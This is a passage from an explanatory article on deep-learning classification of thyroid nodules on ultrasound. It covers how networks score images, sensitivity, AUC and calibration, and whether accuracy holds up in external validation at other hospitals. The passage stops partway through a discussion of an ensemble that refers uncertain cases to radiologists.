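# Deep-learning diagnosis of thyroid nodules on ultrasound: how reliable it is outside the hospital where it was trained

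## Thyroid nodules, ultrasound, and how a diagnostic network is built and tested

Deep-learning diagnosis of thyroid nodules uses neural networks to estimate, from an ultrasound image, whether a lump in the thyroid, a hormone-producing gland at the front of the neck, is cancer. Radiologists already grade these lumps by eye on ultrasound, but they often disagree with one another. A network gives each image a malignancy score, which in many published tests separates benign from malignant nodules about as well as radiologists do. In *Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of thyroid diseases*, Zhao, Xue and colleagues (2026) counted six PubMed articles on deep learning and thyroid imaging for 2018 and 122 for 2024. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound* that nearly all the evidence comes from the past records of single hospitals. It is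 harder to establish whether a network stays accurate at another hospital, where the patients, scanners and operators are different.

### How common nodules are, and how few are dangerous

The *2023 European Thyroid Association Clinical Practice Guidelines for thyroid nodule management* (Durante, Hegedüs and colleagues, 2023) define a nodule as a discrete lesion that ultrasound can distinguish from the surrounding gland, and estimate that up to 60% of adults have at least one. *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules* (Moorthy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), a consensus statement for British clinics, puts the figure at up to 68%. Doctors find many nodules during a scan for something else.

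Few thyroid nodules are malignant, but the reported rate depends on which patients are counted. The European guideline gives 1 to 5% for unselected nodules, while specialist centres report 7 to 15%. Grussendorf, Ruschenburg and Brabant (2022), in *Malignancy rates in thyroid nodules*, reviewed the records of 17,592 patients with a nodule larger than 1 cm at an outpatient centre in Stuttgart and found confirmed cancer in 189 (1.1%). They attribute the gap to selection, because specialist centres receive patients whom another doctor already found worrying, and many published series count only the nodules that surgeons removed. The Stuttgart centre discharged more than half its patients after the first assessment, so some cancers may have been diagnosed elsewhere. Still, the national figures fit the low estimate much better. A rate of 7 to 15% would imply at least 560,000 Germans with thyroid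 cancer, but the 25-year prevalence is about 103,000.

Overdiagnosis is the discovery of a disease that would never have harmed the patient. It can happen with thyroid cancer because most cases are papillary, a type that usually grows slowly. Autopsy studies find small papillary cancers in roughly one in ten people who died of something else. *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer* (Francis, Davies and colleagues, 2026) used a computer simulation of the US population to estimate how many patients would have died of their cancer without early treatment. The estimated share of overdiagnosed cases between 1991 and 2019 was 72% under the most pessimistic assumption, that every cancer still confined to the thyroid or the area around it immediately became as deadly as one that had spread to distant organs. The share was 94% under the most optimistic assumption, that untreated tumours progressed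 at their natural pace and patients received treatment only after distant spread.

Those percentages are based only on deaths, so a tumour that would have pressed on the windpipe without killing the patient counts as overdiagnosed. The share of cancers that doctors could safely have left alone is therefore probably somewhat lower. But overdiagnosis itself is hard to dispute, since US incidence has risen by 250% since 1990 with no improvement in mortality.

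False alarms therefore harm patients in two ways. A benign nodule that looks malignant leads to a needle biopsy and sometimes to an operation, which can damage the nerve that moves the vocal cords and, if the surgeon removes the whole gland, leaves the patient taking hormone tablets for life. Finding a harmless cancer leads to the same operation, but every accuracy table counts it as a correct diagnosis because the tissue was malignant.

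### From ultrasound to surgery

When a doctor feels a lump in a patient's thyroid, the patient first has a blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone, because a nodule that overproduces thyroid hormone is rarely malignant and seldom needs a biopsy. The patient then has an ultrasound, and the nodule is graded using a TI-RADS (Thyroid Imaging Reporting and Data System), one of several scoring systems that assign a level of risk based on a nodule's appearance.

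Tessler, Middleton and colleagues (2017) describe the American College of Radiology's scoring system in *ACR Thyroid Imaging, Reporting and Data System (TI-RADS)*. The radiologist adds up points for composition, brightness, shape, margin and bright spots inside the nodule. A solid nodule gets 2 points, and another 2 if it is darker than the surrounding gland. If it has a smooth edge and no other suspicious features, the total is 4, which makes it "moderately suspicious" (level TR4), and the system recommends a biopsy if it measures 1.5 cm or more. Tiny bright specks, which can be the calcium deposits of papillary cancer, add 3 points. This makes the nodule "highly suspicious" (TR5) and lowers the biopsy threshold to 1 cm, so whether a 1.2 cm nodule is biopsied or rescanned can depend on whether one radiologist sees specks.

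Readers often disagree when they assess nodules on ultrasound. Zhao and colleagues cite agreement between observers of 0.34 to 0.44 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The systems for deciding which nodules to biopsy also differ. A solid 2.2 cm nodule that is as bright as the gland around it and has no suspicious features gets a follow-up scan under the American rules, which set the biopsy threshold for this grade at 2.5 cm. Under the European system, EU-TIRADS, the threshold is 2 cm, so the same nodule qualifies for a biopsy. Durante and colleagues cite a prospective comparison of five such systems in 477 patients, in which the reduction in biopsies would have ranged from 17% (the Korean system) to 53% (the American College's). An international group has begun work on a single system to replace them. *International Expert Consensus on US Lexicon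 for Thyroid Nodules* (2023), the group's first product, sets out a shared vocabulary.

No TI-RADS aims to catch every cancer. Tessler and colleagues write that "diagnosing every thyroid malignancy should not be our goal", and they set their size limits accordingly. Designers built and tested these systems mainly on papillary cancer. According to the European guideline, the systems are substantially less sensitive for the follicular variant of papillary cancer and even less sensitive for follicular carcinoma, the second most common type in the Stuttgart records.

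The biopsy is called fine-needle aspiration (FNA). A doctor uses ultrasound to guide a thin needle into the nodule and draws out cells. A pathologist examines the cells (cytology) and usually reports one of the six categories of the Bethesda system. *Cytology and Histology of Thyroid Nodules* (Cochand-Priollet and Maleki, 2023) lists the average risk of cancer for each category, including 4% for a benign result, 74% for "suspicious for malignancy" and 97% for "malignant". If the sample has too few cells to read, the risk is 13%, and doctors usually repeat the FNA.

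The remaining results are indeterminate. They are "atypia of undetermined significance", with a 22% risk of cancer, and "follicular neoplasm", with a 30% risk. No pathologist can tell from an FNA sample whether a follicular tumour is cancerous, because that depends on whether it has broken through its capsule or into blood vessels, which loose cells cannot show. Patients in these two groups may have a second FNA, a genetic test on the cells, a period of monitoring, or an operation to remove half the thyroid, largely to find out whether the nodule is cancerous. The percentages are probably too high, at least for atypia, because surgeons operate mostly on nodules that also look worrying for other reasons.

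Testing a network requires a reference standard, meaning a diagnosis to take as true. Histology, the examination of whole tissue under the microscope, requires surgery, so it exists only for patients who had a reason for an operation. Researchers therefore mix standards. In *Experience-dependent integration of a commercial AI system with C-TIRADS*, a single-hospital study that combined a commercial product with the Chinese TI-RADS, surgery confirmed all 226 malignant nodules but only 24 of the 163 benign ones. The other 139 counted as benign based on an FNA and a stable size at two or more follow-up visits. This is reasonable, since nobody should have thyroid surgery just to improve a dataset, but it makes the benign labels less certain than the malignant ones.

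Labels can also change after they are assigned. In 2016 an expert panel decided that one encapsulated, non-invasive tumour, until then classed as a form of papillary cancer, behaves so mildly that it should no longer be called cancer. A network trained on records from before that decision may have learned from a slightly different definition of malignancy than pathologists now use.

### How a network turns an image into a score

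An ultrasound image is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel from black to white. Most of the grid shows muscle, windpipe, blood vessels and normal gland, so the first step is to cut out the region of interest, a crop around the nodule. In many studies a person draws the crop by hand. In others a second network draws a box around each nodule it detects or traces the outline pixel by pixel. If an experienced radiologist drew every crop in the study but software draws them in the clinic, the study hasn't tested the software's cropping, which can introduce errors.

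The crop then goes into a convolutional network, still the most common kind in this field. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights, often three by three, that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the results. Suppose the filter's left column holds −1, the middle column 0 and the right column +1. Over an even grey area, the sum is zero. Where a dark nodule (pixel value 20) lies to the left of brighter gland (120), the sum is 3 × 120 − 3 × 20 = 300. This large sum marks a vertical edge, and the filter's outputs together form a map of such edges.

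One layer holds dozens of filters and so produces dozens of maps. The network sets negative values to zero, shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and passes them to the next layer, whose filters work on the maps and no longer on the pixels. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a jagged margin or a cluster of bright specks. The last layer takes a weighted sum *z* of whatever remains and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

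*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The weights start out random, or come from a network that other researchers trained on everyday photographs, and training adjusts them using images with known diagnoses. For each image the computer calculates a penalty, usually −ln *p* if the nodule was malignant and −ln(1 − *p*) if it was benign. A cancer with a score of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.1, while one with a score of 0.01 gets 4.6. Backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the penalty, and the computer shifts every weight a little to lower the penalty. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The network can learn any pattern that lowers the penalty on the training images, whether or not a pathologist would recognise it.

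To turn the network's score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold above which the nodule counts as malignant. A low threshold catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. The right balance depends on what happens next, which may be a biopsy or just another scan in a year.

Transformers, a newer design, divide the image into patches and calculate how much weight each patch should give to every other patch, so distant parts of the image can influence each other from the first layer on. Video models use the sequence of frames from a sweep of the probe instead of a single still image, so the score depends less on which frame the operator chose to save.

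### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a network grades 1,000 nodules, of which 100 are malignant. The numbers are invented.

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Network calls it malignant** | 90 | 180 |
| **Network calls it benign** | 10 | 720 |

Sensitivity is the share of malignant nodules that the network classifies as malignant, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of benign nodules that it classifies as benign, 720 of 900, or 80%. A patient who has a result needs the predictive values, which are read along the rows of the table. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are malignant, 90 of 270, or 33%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are benign, 720 of 730, or 98.6%. Both values would be different in a group with a higher or lower proportion of malignant nodules.

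All four figures are calculated at a single threshold. Most papers lead with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which doesn't require choosing one. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant nodule scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

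The AUC is useful for comparing networks, but it is easy to read too much into it. If the scanner at a new hospital lowers every score by 0.2, the ranking of the nodules and the AUC stay the same. But with the threshold still at 0.5, a cancer that would have scored 0.6 now scores 0.4, so the network calls it benign and the patient goes home. A paper that reports only the AUC from a second hospital therefore shows that the network can still rank nodules there, but not that its calls are right.

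Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a network is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 nodules with a score of 0.2 will be malignant. Halving every score would ruin that calibration without changing the AUC. Calibration matters because doctors decide how to manage a nodule based on its risk of malignancy. A doctor who would biopsy at 10% and wait at 3% needs the score to match the actual risk.

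### What each kind of test can show

In every serious study, researchers test the network on images that were not used to train it. The usefulness of the result depends on how they chose those images.

The weakest way to divide images into training and test sets is at random. A patient usually has several pictures of the same nodule, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. The network can then score well by recognising nodules from the training set. Splitting by patient, with all of a patient's images in the same set, removes this problem and takes no extra work, so a study that does not mention it deserves some suspicion.

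A stricter test uses later patients from the same hospital. For example, a network trained on images from 2015 to 2019 could be tested on images from 2020. This can reveal whether the network performs worse after a new scanner arrives or referrals change, but the sonographers, their habits and the pathology laboratory mostly stay the same. This test and both kinds of split are internal tests, because the cases come from a hospital that supplied the training data.

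In external validation, researchers run the finished network, unchanged, on cases from hospitals that supplied no training data. Internal tests cannot replace this step because a network can learn patterns that hold only at the hospital where it was trained. Suppose a hospital sends its most suspicious nodules to one specialist, whose scanner produces slightly darker images. Darkness then predicts cancer at that hospital, and the network will learn to use it. The pattern also holds in the held-out images, however carefully the researchers split them, and in images from the following year. The network therefore passes every internal test with a rule that is useless at other hospitals. An internal test measures how well the network has learned the patterns in one hospital's data, whether or not they come from the disease. Any difference between the training data and the data in use is called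 dataset shift, and only data from elsewhere can show its effect.

If researchers pool images from five hospitals and split them at random, the test is multi-centre but not external, because the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images. An external test must also keep the network's original threshold. If researchers pick a new one after seeing the new hospital's results, they have tested only how well the network ranks nodules, because the threshold was fitted to those results. Even a proper external validation covers only the hospitals in it, which may closely resemble the original one.

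Such tests are still uncommon. Guo and colleagues summarise representative work on thyroid ultrasound, from nodule detection to automated reporting, in ten entries, and only two had multi-centre external validation. Their list is not exhaustive, but it gives a rough idea of how common such validation is.

### Three views

Some researchers hold that a network trained on enough varied images keeps most of its accuracy at hospitals that supplied none of those images. Others hold that accuracy falls so much and so unpredictably on new patients and scanners that published figures are a poor guide to any particular clinic. A third view is that the networks are already good enough to assist a doctor who makes the final decision, provided each hospital first tests the network on its own patients.

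Researchers disagree about how much a network's performance drops outside the hospital where it was trained, and whether it drops because the network fails on unfamiliar images or because the second hospital's nodules are harder to diagnose. They also disagree about which differences between scanners and operators reduce performance, and whether the patients in these studies, many of whom were about to have surgery, resemble people who come to an ordinary clinic with a lump. Finally, they disagree about how much the few trials in working clinics and the tests of commercial products can settle.

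## The case that accuracy carries over to other hospitals

A papillary cancer has the same jagged margin and bright specks at every hospital, so a network that has learned those features should recognise them anywhere. But it may instead learn to associate cancer with something incidental, such as the darker pictures from one specialist's scanner. Varied training data should reduce that risk. If the data include fifty hospitals where darkness is unrelated to cancer, a rule based on darkness produces wrong scores and large penalties, so training shifts the network's weights towards features that hold everywhere. Researchers who take this view expect a network trained on a large and varied enough collection to lose only a little accuracy at a new hospital and to perform about as well there as skilled radiologists.

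### A network from Tianjin, tested in Jilin and Weihai

In *Diagnosis of thyroid cancer using deep convolutional neural network models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 312,399 images from 17,627 patients with thyroid cancer and 25,325 controls at Tianjin Cancer Hospital in northern China. They tested it on 1,118 other patients from the same hospital, and on 154 patients from a hospital in Jilin and 1,420 from one in Weihai, neither of which had supplied training images. Six skilled thyroid radiologists read cases from all three hospitals for comparison. The accuracy figures below are the share of all patients classified correctly, as listed by Ridley in *AI bolsters diagnostic accuracy of thyroid ultrasound*.

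| | Tianjin (internal) | Jilin (external) | Weihai (external) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, network | 0.947 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Sensitivity, network | 93.4% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Sensitivity, radiologists | 96.9% | 92.9% | 89.0% |
| Specificity, network | 86.1% | 86.9% | 87.8% |
| Specificity, radiologists | 59.4% | 57.1% | 68.6% |
| Accuracy, network | 89.8% | 85.7% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy, radiologists | 78.8% | 72.7% | 77.4% |

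Supporters of this view can point to the first row, where the AUC fell by less than 0.04 at each outside hospital. The 95% confidence interval for Jilin (0.865 to 0.958) includes the Tianjin figure, but with 154 patients it is too wide to support a firm conclusion. The Weihai interval (0.891 to 0.925) lies entirely below the Tianjin one, so some loss there is very likely, though it is modest for a different city with different staff.

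The second row is less reassuring because sensitivity fell by about nine points while specificity barely changed, so the network lost accuracy mainly by missing more cancers. It missed 6.6% of cancers in Tianjin, 15.7% in Jilin and 15.3% in Weihai. In a clinic with 1,000 nodules, 100 of them malignant, it would miss about 7 cancers at the Tianjin rate and 15 at the Weihai rate. A patient with a benign result would have a 0.8% chance of cancer at the Tianjin rate and a 1.9% chance at the Weihai rate.

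The AUC looks steady partly because it is close to its maximum of 1, where a small drop can mean a large relative increase in errors. At an AUC of 0.947, the network ranks 5.3% of pairs (one malignant nodule, one benign) in the wrong order. At 0.908 it misranks 9.2%, an increase of nearly three quarters. The AUC also averages over all thresholds, whereas a patient's diagnosis depends on only one.

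A lower threshold in Weihai would recover some of the missed cancers, but probably not many. Suppose that the scores of malignant and benign cases each follow a bell curve of the same width. Giving up the 1.7 points of specificity that the network gained in Weihai would then raise sensitivity from 84.7% to between 86% and 87%. To get sensitivity back to 93.4%, the hospital would have to accept a specificity of about 75%, which means false alarms in about a quarter of people without cancer, compared with 14% in Tianjin. On that assumption, most of the loss occurs because the network is worse at ranking malignant cases above benign ones in Weihai, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

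### Who was in the comparison, and who counted as healthy

In Weihai and Tianjin, the sensitivities and specificities probably cover fewer patients than the AUCs do. In Jilin, they fit the full set of 154 patients, with 59 of 70 cancers and 73 of 84 controls classified correctly. But in Weihai the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 77.0% to 90.7%, which is much too wide for 1,420 patients. A sample of 274 would explain the width, since classifying 100 of 118 cancers and 137 of 156 controls correctly reproduces the network's published sensitivity, specificity and accuracy. The same arithmetic gives a sample of about 500 in Tianjin. These counts are reconstructed from the published results, but smaller samples are plausible because people had to read the images, and the Weihai set alone contains 11,039.

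On the reconstructed counts, the network missed 17 of 256 cancers in Tianjin and 29 of 188 at the two outside hospitals. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. The radiologists also caught a smaller share of cancers outside Tianjin, so harder cases may explain part of the network's drop in sensitivity.

The labels are also a concern. Sixteen Tianjin radiologists made the clinical diagnoses for the training set, and only people with suspected cancer had a pathological examination. Some controls were labelled cancer-free because a doctor had found nothing suspicious, based largely on the same ultrasound images that the network received. In the test sets, too, Li and colleagues guarantee pathology only for people whose clinical examination had raised suspicion. A cancer that looked harmless to both the doctor and the network would count as a correct benign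 diagnosis.

Controls of this kind could also inflate specificity by being unusually easy to classify, but the radiologists' results suggest that the ones they read were not. They called about 41% of the Tianjin controls and 43% of the Jilin controls malignant, which is hard to explain if most of those controls looked harmless. Either many of the benign nodules looked suspicious or the radiologists were reading very cautiously.

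### A better result outside than inside

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Deep Learning Model for Multicenter Classification of Thyroid Nodules*, reported no loss of accuracy at other hospitals. Their ensemble combines several networks to produce one answer. One network, trained on 3,000 hand-outlined images, traces the nodule's outline. Several classifiers then receive the cropped image and the outline, and the system either averages their scores or takes a majority vote. The classifiers receive the outline because a network given only the raw image may lose information about the nodule's shape.

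The researchers trained the ensemble on images from hospitals in Tianjin, Jilin and Cangzhou. Every patient had undergone surgery, so histology confirmed both the benign and the malignant labels. The doubt about the controls in the 2019 study therefore does not apply here. The external test used 1,032 images from a fourth hospital, Peking University BinHai, which the researchers had kept out of training because its images differed so much in style, clarity and type of machine. The AUC was 0.979 at BinHai, compared with 0.941 on test images from Tianjin. Sensitivity at BinHai was 95.88% and specificity was 93.75%.

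This would strongly support the view if the numbers were consistent. An unfamiliar scanner is unlikely to make a network more accurate, so the BinHai nodules were probably easier to tell apart, which can hide any accuracy lost because of the change of scanner.

The published figures also contradict one another. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them. For the Tianjin images, Wei and colleagues report a sensitivity of 93.77%, a specificity of 94.44% and an accuracy of 98.51%, which is impossible, yet the abstract leads with that accuracy. The BinHai accuracy of 95.76% is possible only if about 94% of the scored cases were malignant, but the paper lists 530 malignant and 502 benign images, which would give an accuracy of 94.8%. These may be reporting errors rather than experimental ones. Still, an AUC of 0.979 from the same results deserves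 little weight until somebody repeats the test.

The 2020 study is not independent of the 2019 study. Both networks were trained on images from Tianjin, the two papers share five authors, and the Jilin hospital used as an outside test in 2019 supplied training images in 2020.

### Does variety in the training data help?

The 2019 collection was very large, but it came from one hospital. Guo and colleagues write that most networks perform clearly worse in external tests at several hospitals. They attribute this to selection bias at the single hospitals that supplied the training data and to differences between datasets. If they are right, a network trained on images from many hospitals should do better in such tests.

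Xu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizability and Diagnostic Performance of AI Models for Thyroid US*, studied 10,023 consecutive patients from 208 hospitals across China, scanned on equipment from 12 vendors between November 2017 and January 2019. Pathology confirmed every diagnosis. The researchers built separate networks to find the nodule, trace its outline and classify it. They trained versions of these networks on all of the data and on parts of it, so they could compare narrow training data with broad.

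In the regional comparison, the classifier trained on nationwide data reached an AUC of 0.86 on nodules from the east coast and 0.84 on both nodules from inland regions and a nationwide test set, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. A classifier trained only on inland data reached 0.64 on both the east coast and nationwide sets, not far above the 0.5 of random scoring. Training on varied equipment also helped, as the classifier trained on images from a mix of vendors had the best AUC in the vendor comparison, 0.98. That test set was presumably easy, since the AUC on the main test set of 1,020 images was 0.90.

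The large gap between 0.64 and 0.86 is the most direct evidence that the choice of training data matters, but it does not quite show that accuracy carries over to a region absent from that data. The nationwide training data included the east coast, so the improvement there shows the benefit of training on images from the region where the network will be used. For a hospital in a region outside the collection, the relevant figure is the inland classifier's 0.64. The nationwide collection was also larger than any of its parts, so some of the gain may come from the number of images rather than their variety.

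A cleaner experiment would train one network on 10,000 images from a single region and another on 10,000 images from ten regions, then test both in an eleventh. The abstract of the 2023 paper describes neither this test nor a split in which some of the 208 hospitals supplied only test images. Some hospitals may therefore have supplied both training and test images, which could have raised the nationwide figures of 0.84 to 0.86. All 208 hospitals are in China, which limits their variety. Every study of external datasets pooled in *Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound* also came from Asia.

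The best evidence that accuracy can carry over comes from AI-Thyroid, even though this network was trained without such variety. In *Artificial Intelligence Model Assisting Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis and Management*, Ha, Lee and colleagues trained it on 19,711 images of 6,163 patients from a single large referral hospital, where its AUC was 0.939. In 4,820 patients from 24 hospitals, its AUC was 0.922, with a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 81.5%. In a second test set of 2,367 patients, the AUC was 0.938, the sensitivity 89.9% and the specificity 81.6%.

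A drop in AUC of 0.017 across 24 hospitals is among the smallest in this literature, and with that many hospitals the result is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of test site. The AUC also did not differ significantly between settings with more than 15% malignant nodules and those with fewer, which matters because ordinary clinics see far fewer cancers than specialist centres do. The network still missed 13% of the cancers in the larger test set.

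So a network trained at one hospital can stay accurate at others, though some networks lose accuracy. *Diagnosis of thyroid nodules on ultrasonography by a deep convolutional neural network* reports AUCs of 0.898 to 0.937 at the home hospital and 0.821 to 0.885 at three others. Training on varied data probably makes accuracy more likely to carry over. But the success of AI-Thyroid suggests that something else matters too, perhaps the quality of the images and labels or how closely the test hospitals resemble the first one.

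### Keeping pace with radiologists

The second half of the claim is that the network still matches skilled readers at the new hospital. Li and colleagues conclude that its sensitivity was similar to the radiologists' and its specificity was better. The conclusion about specificity is well supported, since the network scored 19 to 30 percentage points higher at all three hospitals. But "similar" overstates its sensitivity, because the radiologists caught significantly more cancers in Tianjin (p = 0.003) and Jilin (p = 0.048). The difference was compatible with chance only in Weihai, where a real gap of four points could easily go undetected in a sample of 118 cancers.

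In Jilin, the network missed 11 of 70 cancers and the radiologists missed 5, but the network raised about 11 false alarms among 84 controls, compared with 36 for the radiologists. The network's overall accuracy was higher because that measure counts both kinds of error equally, though it is debatable whether a clinic should. Many thyroid cancers grow so slowly that a late diagnosis does no harm, and about 25 fewer false alarms could spare people biopsies and operations. But the figures don't show whether the six additional missed cancers included an aggressive type, which would make the trade-off much worse.

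Wei and colleagues compared their network with three radiologists, who had between 8 and more than 30 years of experience, on 1,000 images. The network's accuracy was 93.70%, higher than that of any one radiologist. The three radiologists reached 95.43% by voting, and combining their readings with the network's gave 96.54%. All 1,000 images came from the hospitals that had supplied the training data. Wei and colleagues split those hospitals' images at random and state only that no training image appeared in the test set, which may have included other images of the same nodules. The comparison therefore favours the network and does not test it at BinHai.

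In the 208-hospital study, the classifier's AUC was 0.87 for single images and 0.90 for whole patients. The six radiologists, three senior and three junior, had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.85 for images and 0.82 to 0.88 for patients. The researchers also combined the two by raising the radiologist's Chinese TI-RADS grade one level whenever the classifier called a nodule malignant. This raised the radiologists' AUCs for images to between 0.85 and 0.88, roughly the same as the classifier's alone, so the radiologists may have added little that the classifier had missed.

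Xu and colleagues list the research department of a company, Shanghai Aitrox Technology, among their affiliations. Company ties are common in this field and don't make the results wrong, but they are a reason to want a group with no stake in the outcome to repeat the study, particularly to test the claim that the classifier outperformed every radiologist, senior or junior.

AI-Thyroid helped trainees more than faculty radiologists. With its help, the AUC of four trainees rose from 0.854 to 0.945, their sensitivity from 84.2% to 92.7% and their specificity from 72.9% to 86.6%. The AUC of two faculty radiologists rose from 0.914 to 0.939. Their sensitivity rose from 78.6% to 85.5%, a gain that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), and their specificity hardly changed. The doctors worked in a simulated reading session, so these results measure their performance with the network without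 the time pressure of a clinic.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

One way to get more variety is to use a foundation model, a network trained first on a broad collection of images and then adapted to particular tasks. *A Fully Open and Generalizable Foundation Model for Ultrasound Clinical Applications* (2025) applies one, called EchoCare, to thyroid, breast and liver images. EchoCare outperformed the other networks in the comparison and reached an AUC of 0.865 on a dataset of thyroid nodules. This cannot be compared directly with the Tianjin network's higher AUC in Weihai, because the two networks were tested on different nodules. A single figure for one dataset also cannot show how much accuracy the model loses when it moves from a familiar hospital to a new one.

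Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based multimodal multitask analysis of thyroid ultrasound image features*, measured how much accuracy is lost at other hospitals. They trained a network on images collected over 13 years at Southwest Hospital in Chongqing, then tested it at three other Chinese hospitals on patients who had undergone surgery. The network first grades the features radiologists look at, including brightness, shape and margin, and decision trees then help to turn these grades into a diagnosis. In principle this should help it stay accurate at other hospitals, because the features mean the same thing everywhere.

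| | Lesions | AUC | Cancers missed | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest (internal) | 2,163 | 0.951 | 23 of 1,739 (1.3%) | 65.6% |
| Dazu | 156 | 0.816 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) | 69.7% |
| Xi'an | 356 | 0.871 | 30 of 310 (9.7%) | 58.7% |
| Fuyang | 201 | 0.837 | 23 of 160 (14.4%) | 58.5% |

The AUC started almost where the Tianjin network's did but fell two to four times as far. Sensitivity dropped at all three outside hospitals, as it had in Jilin and Weihai, and this time specificity also fell at two of the three. The AUC again predicted missed cancers poorly. Dazu had the lowest AUC of the four hospitals but the smallest share of missed cancers among the three outside ones. It had only 57 cancers, though, so the order could easily change.

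Supporters of varied training data can fairly reply that a network trained at one hospital does not test their idea, and that the three outside groups are small, with 651 patients in all. The result still weakens the simpler claim that a large collection is enough. Southwest Hospital supplied data from 6,884 patients, slightly more than the hospital behind AI-Thyroid, yet the loss of accuracy was several times greater.

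Gui and colleagues also checked calibration, which few of these studies report. In Xi'an, the predicted probability of cancer differed from the observed frequency by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 7 at Southwest, although they call the results excellent and Xi'an's the best. An error of that size could easily change the decision of a doctor who would biopsy at a 10% risk and wait at 3%.

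## The case that accuracy does not carry over

A network's ranking of nodules, its probabilities and its threshold can all fail at a new hospital. Researchers who doubt that accuracy carries over add that doctors get no reliable warning when this happens. The network returns a number between 0 and 1 for every image, even one unlike anything in its training data, and a doctor can't tell from a score of 0.03 alone whether it is wrong. If the nodule is cancerous, the mistake may go unnoticed for years, because doctors rarely biopsy nodules that look harmless.

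One possible remedy is a system that refers doubtful images to a radiologist. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Calibrated Selective Prediction Using Deep Ensembles for ROI-Based Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound Classification*, and they tested it, unchanged, on images from another source. Theirs is one of the few thyroid ultrasound studies to check the ranking, probabilities, thresholds and warning signal on the same images.

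### Two public collections

The training images came from TN5000, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe as the largest open collection of professionally labelled thyroid nodule images. It holds 5,000 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The images came from the Cancer Hospital of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, according to *Malignancy-Aware Dual-Task Heatmap Decoupling for thyroid ultrasound nodule detection and classification*. About 71% of the nodules are malignant, many times the rate in an ordinary clinic.

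The test used 614 images from a second collection, TN3K, of which 236 (38%) show a malignant nodule. Sources differ on where TN3K's images came from. *Mamba- and ResNet-Based Dual-Branch Network for Ultrasound Thyroid Nodule Segmentation* traces all 3,493 to 2,421 patients at Zhujiang Hospital, whereas *Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound Images with Conformal Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) describes them as coming from several centres and devices. According to *HFSUNet*, the curators chose the images from more than 30,000 and kept only those with a clearly defined nodule and no large colour artefacts. Routine scans are messier, so TN3K is probably an easier test than clinical use in that respect.

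### How the system decides what to refer

The system is an ensemble of five ConvNeXt-Tiny convolutional networks. All five learned from the same images but with different random seeds, so their weights differ slightly. The system uses their average score as the probability of cancer and the spread of their scores as the warning signal.

Sadib and colleagues measure that spread with mutual information. It relies on entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability *q* is:

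*H*(*q*) = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)

Entropy is 0 when *q* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, 0.693, at 0.5. Mutual information is the entropy of the average score *p̄* minus the average entropy of the five separate scores:

MI = *H*(*p̄*) − [*H*(*p*₁) + *H*(*p*₂) + *H*(*p*₃) + *H*(*p*₄) + *H*(*p*₅)] / 5

If all five networks give 0.5, both terms are 0.693 and the mutual information is 0, because the scores are uncertain but identical. If they give 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but most of the individual scores are close to 0 or 1, and the mutual information is 0.29.

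The system refers an image to a radiologist when its mutual information exceeds 0.00205. The researchers set this limit so that half of a reserved group of TN5000 images would pass, which made it very strict. If the five networks give a nodule scores of 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, the mutual information is 0.0045, so the system refers the nodule even though all five scores indicate that it is very probably malignant.

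If an image passes, the system recommends no biopsy when the average probability is below 0.0204 and fine-needle aspiration when it is 0.613 or above. Images in between also go to a radiologist. Sadib and colleagues chose the lower cut-off so that at least 98% of the reserved nodules below it were benign, and the upper one so that at least 95% of those above it were malignant.

### What happened on TN3K

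The ensemble's AUC fell from 0.94 on held-out TN5000 images to 0.787 on TN3K. In pairs of one malignant and one benign nodule, it therefore rated the benign one as more suspicious about 21% of the time, up from 6%. With a threshold of 0.5 and no referrals, it detected 194 of the 236 cancers (82%) but correctly classified only 216 of the 378 benign nodules (57%). Its overall accuracy was 67%, compared with 62% for calling every nodule benign.

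On TN3K the loss of accuracy was mainly in specificity, which had been 87% on TN5000 at thresholds tuned to that collection. The Tianjin network, by contrast, had missed more cancers in Jilin and Weihai while its specificity held. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an imported network will err towards false alarms or towards missed cancers.

The predicted probabilities were also inaccurate. Expected calibration error measures how far they are from the observed rates of malignancy. Researchers sort the images into bins by predicted probability (ten bins in this study) and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of nodules that proved malignant. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of images in its bin. Suppose a network gives 60 nodules a probability of about 0.1, and 9 of them (15%) are malignant. It gives another 40 a probability of about 0.8, and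 24 of those (60%) are malignant. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.20, so the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

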